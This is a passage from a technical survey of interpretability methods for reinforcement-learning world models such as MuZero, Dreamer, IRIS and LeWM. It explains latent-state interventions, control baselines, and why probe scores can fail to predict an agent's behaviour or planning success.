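| Shift | chosen by the researcher | outputs change as they would if the variable had changed by that amount |
| Erase | $-w\cdot(h-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average state | outputs stop depending on the variable |
| Swap | $w\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h)$ | outputs change as if the variable had its value in the source state |

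A shift can easily produce a state unlike any the network has encountered. If $w\cdot h$ has a standard deviation of 4 in real play, then $\alpha=16$ moves it by four standard deviations. A swap is less likely to cause this problem because the new component comes from a real state, although its combination with the rest of $h$ may still be unusual.

In Pong, a test on MuZero could start from a state in which the ball is approaching the agent's paddle:

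1. Shift the ball's decoded height upwards by 8 pixels.
2. Run the prediction network on the edited state. If the ball is now above the paddle, the probability of moving up should rise, and if it is out of reach, the value should fall.
3. Unroll the dynamics network from both the original and the edited state, with the same actions. The predicted reward should change if the edit turns a hit into a miss.
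4. Apply the probes to the later unrolled states. The ball should stay displaced, and the paddle should be where it was without the edit.

The best reference for judging the edit is the same agent's output on real observations with the ball in the new position. An agent that plays badly may respond wrongly to the real ball too, so this comparison separates the success of the edit from the quality of the agent's play.

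The edit also has to suit the architecture. In MuZero's Atari grid, moving a ball from one cell to the next means removing it from the first and adding it to the second. In Go, changing a stone's colour means editing the 256 numbers at its point. Dreamer's stochastic part consists of discrete categories, so a small shift produces an invalid state, and swapping whole categories or editing the deterministic part works better. If Dreamer then receives a new image, it may immediately undo the edit. Testing the edit in imagined sequences avoids that problem, as does editing things that are off screen.

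Erasure is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable or a later layer may compute it again. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of language models, therefore removes the direction at every layer and every token. The equivalent for MuZero is to erase the direction again after each run of the dynamics network. A new probe fitted after the erasure shows whether any of the variable remains. If it can still recover the variable, unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the agent ignores the variable.

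Sometimes an edit should have no effect. In the coloured-ball game, for example, turning a red ball blue should not change the value. In Dreamer, the same edit might change the decoded picture but not the policy, so the result depends on which output the researcher measures.

The edit can also replace the whole recurrent state. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) did this with recurrent agents that usually took about 250 steps to settle into their final behaviour. Starting them from a stored state of an agent that had already settled cut this to about 50 steps. When the researchers randomized only the stored state's dimensions that their correlation analysis had ranked highest, the time went back to about 250 steps, so the speedup evidently depended on those dimensions.

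### Controls for an edit

The minimum control is a set of random directions of the same length, applied to the same states with the same $\alpha$. *Before Retrieval Begins* makes its random direction perpendicular to the one under test, so the control contains none of it. It also treats a comparison as inconclusive if the random shift alone pushes the output to its limit.

Random directions can be too weak a baseline. In a state of 9,216 numbers, the latent states may barely vary along most random directions, and the agent's networks may barely respond to changes along them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a control direction from a probe fitted on shuffled labels. This probe is fitted by the same procedure as the real one, so it shares any bias toward low-variance directions. The direction for a different variable, such as the score, is another useful comparison.

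An intervention that beats the controls must also change the output in the right way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that should make a language model answer more questions correctly. The model's outputs changed, but none of the seven methods consistently improved its success. One direction raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of equal size on 12 new tasks.

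The Sokoban experiments are a good model for this kind of test. Bush and colleagues added the probes' directions to the agent's state to make it adopt particular plans, and the agent carried them out. As a control, they used directions from randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar length. They predicted that the agent would take a particular route, not merely play differently.

### The IRIS intervention

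Zhang applied the shift to IRIS, the Atari model that predicts the next image as discrete tokens. In Breakout, Zhang shifted the states at layer 5 along the directions of the linear probes. The probe for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.85 at that layer. Zhang measured the change in the predicted token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. The correlation between the size of the shift and the KL divergence was about 0.97 for each of the ball's coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations.

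But almost any direction would give that correlation. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,w^\top F w,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the latent state. The factor $w^\top F w$ is never negative, and it is zero only for directions that have no effect on the output to this order. Along every other direction, a larger shift produces a larger change.

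The factor also cancels out of the correlation. If the shift sizes are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4=0.968$, whether $w$ encodes the ball or nothing recognizable. Zhang's 0.97 is therefore about what the formula gives for an arbitrary direction. The size of the effect could distinguish the ball's direction from others, but Zhang describes no random directions to compare it with.

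At $\alpha=40$, the KL divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle, equivalent to changing a probability of 50 per cent to about 53 and 63 per cent. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. That may be true, but the same $\alpha$ can move the two decoded positions by different numbers of pixels, because the probes' weight vectors have different lengths. The paddle also covers more of the screen. Since the ridge penalty was probably too weak, the ball's probe may also point partly along directions that IRIS hardly uses.

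Zhang also replaced each of the 16 image tokens with a zero, average or random one. The token in the region of the score and bricks affected the prediction most under all three replacements. Each replacement removes everything in a part of the image at once, so this test cannot isolate a variable such as the ball's position.

With little compute, one could run the missing control by drawing 100 random directions, fitting 100 probes on shuffled labels, applying the same shifts, and checking whether the ball's direction has an unusually large effect. The model's decoder could then turn the predicted tokens into an image. If a shift that should move the ball by 8 pixels does so and leaves the paddle and bricks in place, that would be strong evidence that IRIS uses the ball's position, which a correlation with the total change in the output cannot provide.

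### Similar probe scores, different success rates

Comparisons between models show that a probe score can reveal little about behaviour. The clearest case is PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* compares versions of LeWM trained with different additional losses. Each version plans by choosing the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the encoding of a goal image.

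| Version | State probe, $R^2$ | Rank correlation of latent and real distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49% |
| With action prediction | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64% |
| With four additional predictions | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71% |
| With action and goal-directed action prediction | 0.90 | 0.41 | 93% |

This planner weights all directions of the latent space equally, while a probe can give each its own weight. Suppose the latent state is $(0.1p,\,10c)$, where $p$ is the block's position and $c$ is an irrelevant detail. A probe can recover $p$ perfectly by multiplying the first number by 10. But the planner's squared distance to the goal is $0.01(\Delta p)^2+100(\Delta c)^2$, so an error of 1 in the detail counts as much as an error of 100 in the position.

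The rank correlation in the table measures this problem by comparing the planner's ranking of 64 random plans with their ranking by how close each gets to the goal. Better ordering may explain part of the improvement over plain LeWM, but not the rise from 64 to 93 per cent, since those two versions have nearly the same correlation. Once the planner had narrowed its search to its 30 best plans, the correlation was close to zero for all four versions.

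The probe score and the success rate were both low for a fifth version, trained without the loss term that prevents collapse. It had an $R^2$ of −6.14 and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. The differences among the other four versions come from a single training run each, after only one pass through the data. After ten passes, plain LeWM succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the best version 98.7 per cent. The large mismatch between probe scores and success rates may therefore mostly reflect how quickly the models learn.

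A second example is TwoRoom, a task in which a dot moves through a door to a target. Maes and colleagues fitted probes to predict the dot's position from LeWM and two competing models, PLDM and DINO-WM. LeWM and PLDM learn their own encoders, while DINO-WM uses a large pretrained one.

| Model | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, nonlinear probe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 87% |
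| PLDM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 97% |
| DINO-WM | 0.824 | 0.999 | 100% |

The model with the worst linear probe score planned best. Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM's weaker planning comes from a cause such as the dynamics network or the planner, rather than from missing information. They also suggest that LeWM's loss, which spreads the latent states out in many dimensions, does not suit an environment this simple.

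The gap between LeWM and PLDM is small compared with the effect of the test procedure. Singh ran the released LeWM weights on the same 50 episodes with two ways of choosing the goal. Success was 84 per cent with the easier goals and 8 per cent with the harder ones, even though the harder version allowed more steps. Singh's own reimplementation reached 94 per cent with the easier goals. At one stage, Singh was also testing the planner on simplified images unlike those in training, and the planner did worse than random actions while the position probe's $R^2$ stayed at 0.99.

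MuZero and TD-MPC2 should be less vulnerable to the distance problem, because their value heads can learn to ignore irrelevant directions. They are still vulnerable to errors in the dynamics, as in the cart-pole test where a planner had the exact state but wrong transitions.

### A world model that remembers and an actor that forgets

Dreamer's separate policy network can fail even if the world model still contains the information the policy needs. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence. The agent kept all its old experience and continued to train the world model on it. By the end, its return on the second task, SimpleCrossing, had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the passing mark of 0.6.

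Nijjer then tested the world model's own prediction heads on SimpleCrossing. One measure was how much more reward the model predicted at moments of success than at moments without reward. In the final model, this difference was 99, 106 and 101 per cent of what it had been just after the model learned the task. The final model also still predicted when an episode should end.

Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using imagined sequences and no new experience. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs. A second method, which scored the imagined sequences with the frozen reward and value heads and trained the policy to copy the best quarter, restored it in all three, with returns of 0.85 to 0.92. The frozen model must have contained enough information to perform the task, although the original policy no longer acted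 on it.

Nijjer did not probe for named variables such as the agent's position or the openings in the walls. The latent states drifted during training. The reward head kept working because it trained along with them, but a fixed readout of the old task's actions stopped working. A probe fitted just after the second task might therefore have failed at the end, making it look as though the world model had forgotten. The experiment covers only three runs on small tasks, but retraining a policy on a frozen model is a useful test for any Dreamer agent that plays badly despite good probe scores.

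Researchers can also edit the network's weights instead of its states. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched for the smallest set of parameters that DreamerV3 needs to store and act on a memory. In some cases, 0.16 per cent of the parameters were enough for full performance. Sobotka then edited these parameters to change the trained agent's behaviour, which worked 90 per cent of the time on average.

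These edits are better evidence of use than a probe score, because they changed what the agent did. But they do not alone identify the variable in memory. An edit might change the stored content, or it might change only how the policy responds to that content. A probe could distinguish the two. If the agent should remember whether a cue was on the left or right, the decoded side should flip only if the edit changed the stored content.

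### Training a variable into the state

A researcher who wants the latent state to contain a variable can add the probe's error to the training loss. Zahorodnii did this for the recurrent network that predicts Flappy Bird. Its observations are 180 distances to the nearest obstacles, which an autoencoder compresses to eight numbers. With $r_t$ for the recurrent state, $f_{k,t}$ for the true value of variable $k$ and $W_k$ for its probe's weights, the loss is

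$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{k,t}\big(W_k r_t-f_{k,t}\big)^2 .$$

The supervised variables were the bird's height, vertical speed and angle. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 64 also improved the network's predictions of the next observation, which the added term does not directly reward, by about as much as doubling the size of the network. Training also became more stable. With 256 recurrent units, 62.5 per cent of the supervised networks finished training without diverging, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

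As expected, the three supervised variables became easier to decode. The gradient of the added term with respect to the state is $2\lambda\sum_k(W_k r_t-f_{k,t})W_k$, so training repeatedly shifts the state along the probes' directions until the probes predict the right values. A good score on these variables then shows that the training worked, but no longer that predicting observations, rewards or values would have led the network to encode them.

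Variables left out of the added loss are a better test, but the loss can still affect how well they are decoded. Zahorodnii could decode several of them better from the network trained with $\lambda=64$ than from an untrained one, but not from the network trained with $\lambda=0$. Zahorodnii suggests that the $\lambda=64$ network had developed a more complete model of the game. Some of the gain could also come from correlations, because the bird's height partly predicts where the gap between the pipes is. The probe should therefore target only what the supervised variables leave unexplained. Tests for spontaneous encoding should use the network with $\lambda=0$.

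Supervising a variable does not guarantee that the agent uses it either. The network could keep the bird's height in a part of its state that only the probe reads. The Memory Maze agent that Pasukonis and colleagues trained with a probe loss scored higher, which suggests its policy used the added information. Erasing the supervised directions from the trained agent's state, and comparing the drop in score with the drop from erasing random directions, would show how much its performance depends on the supervised ones.
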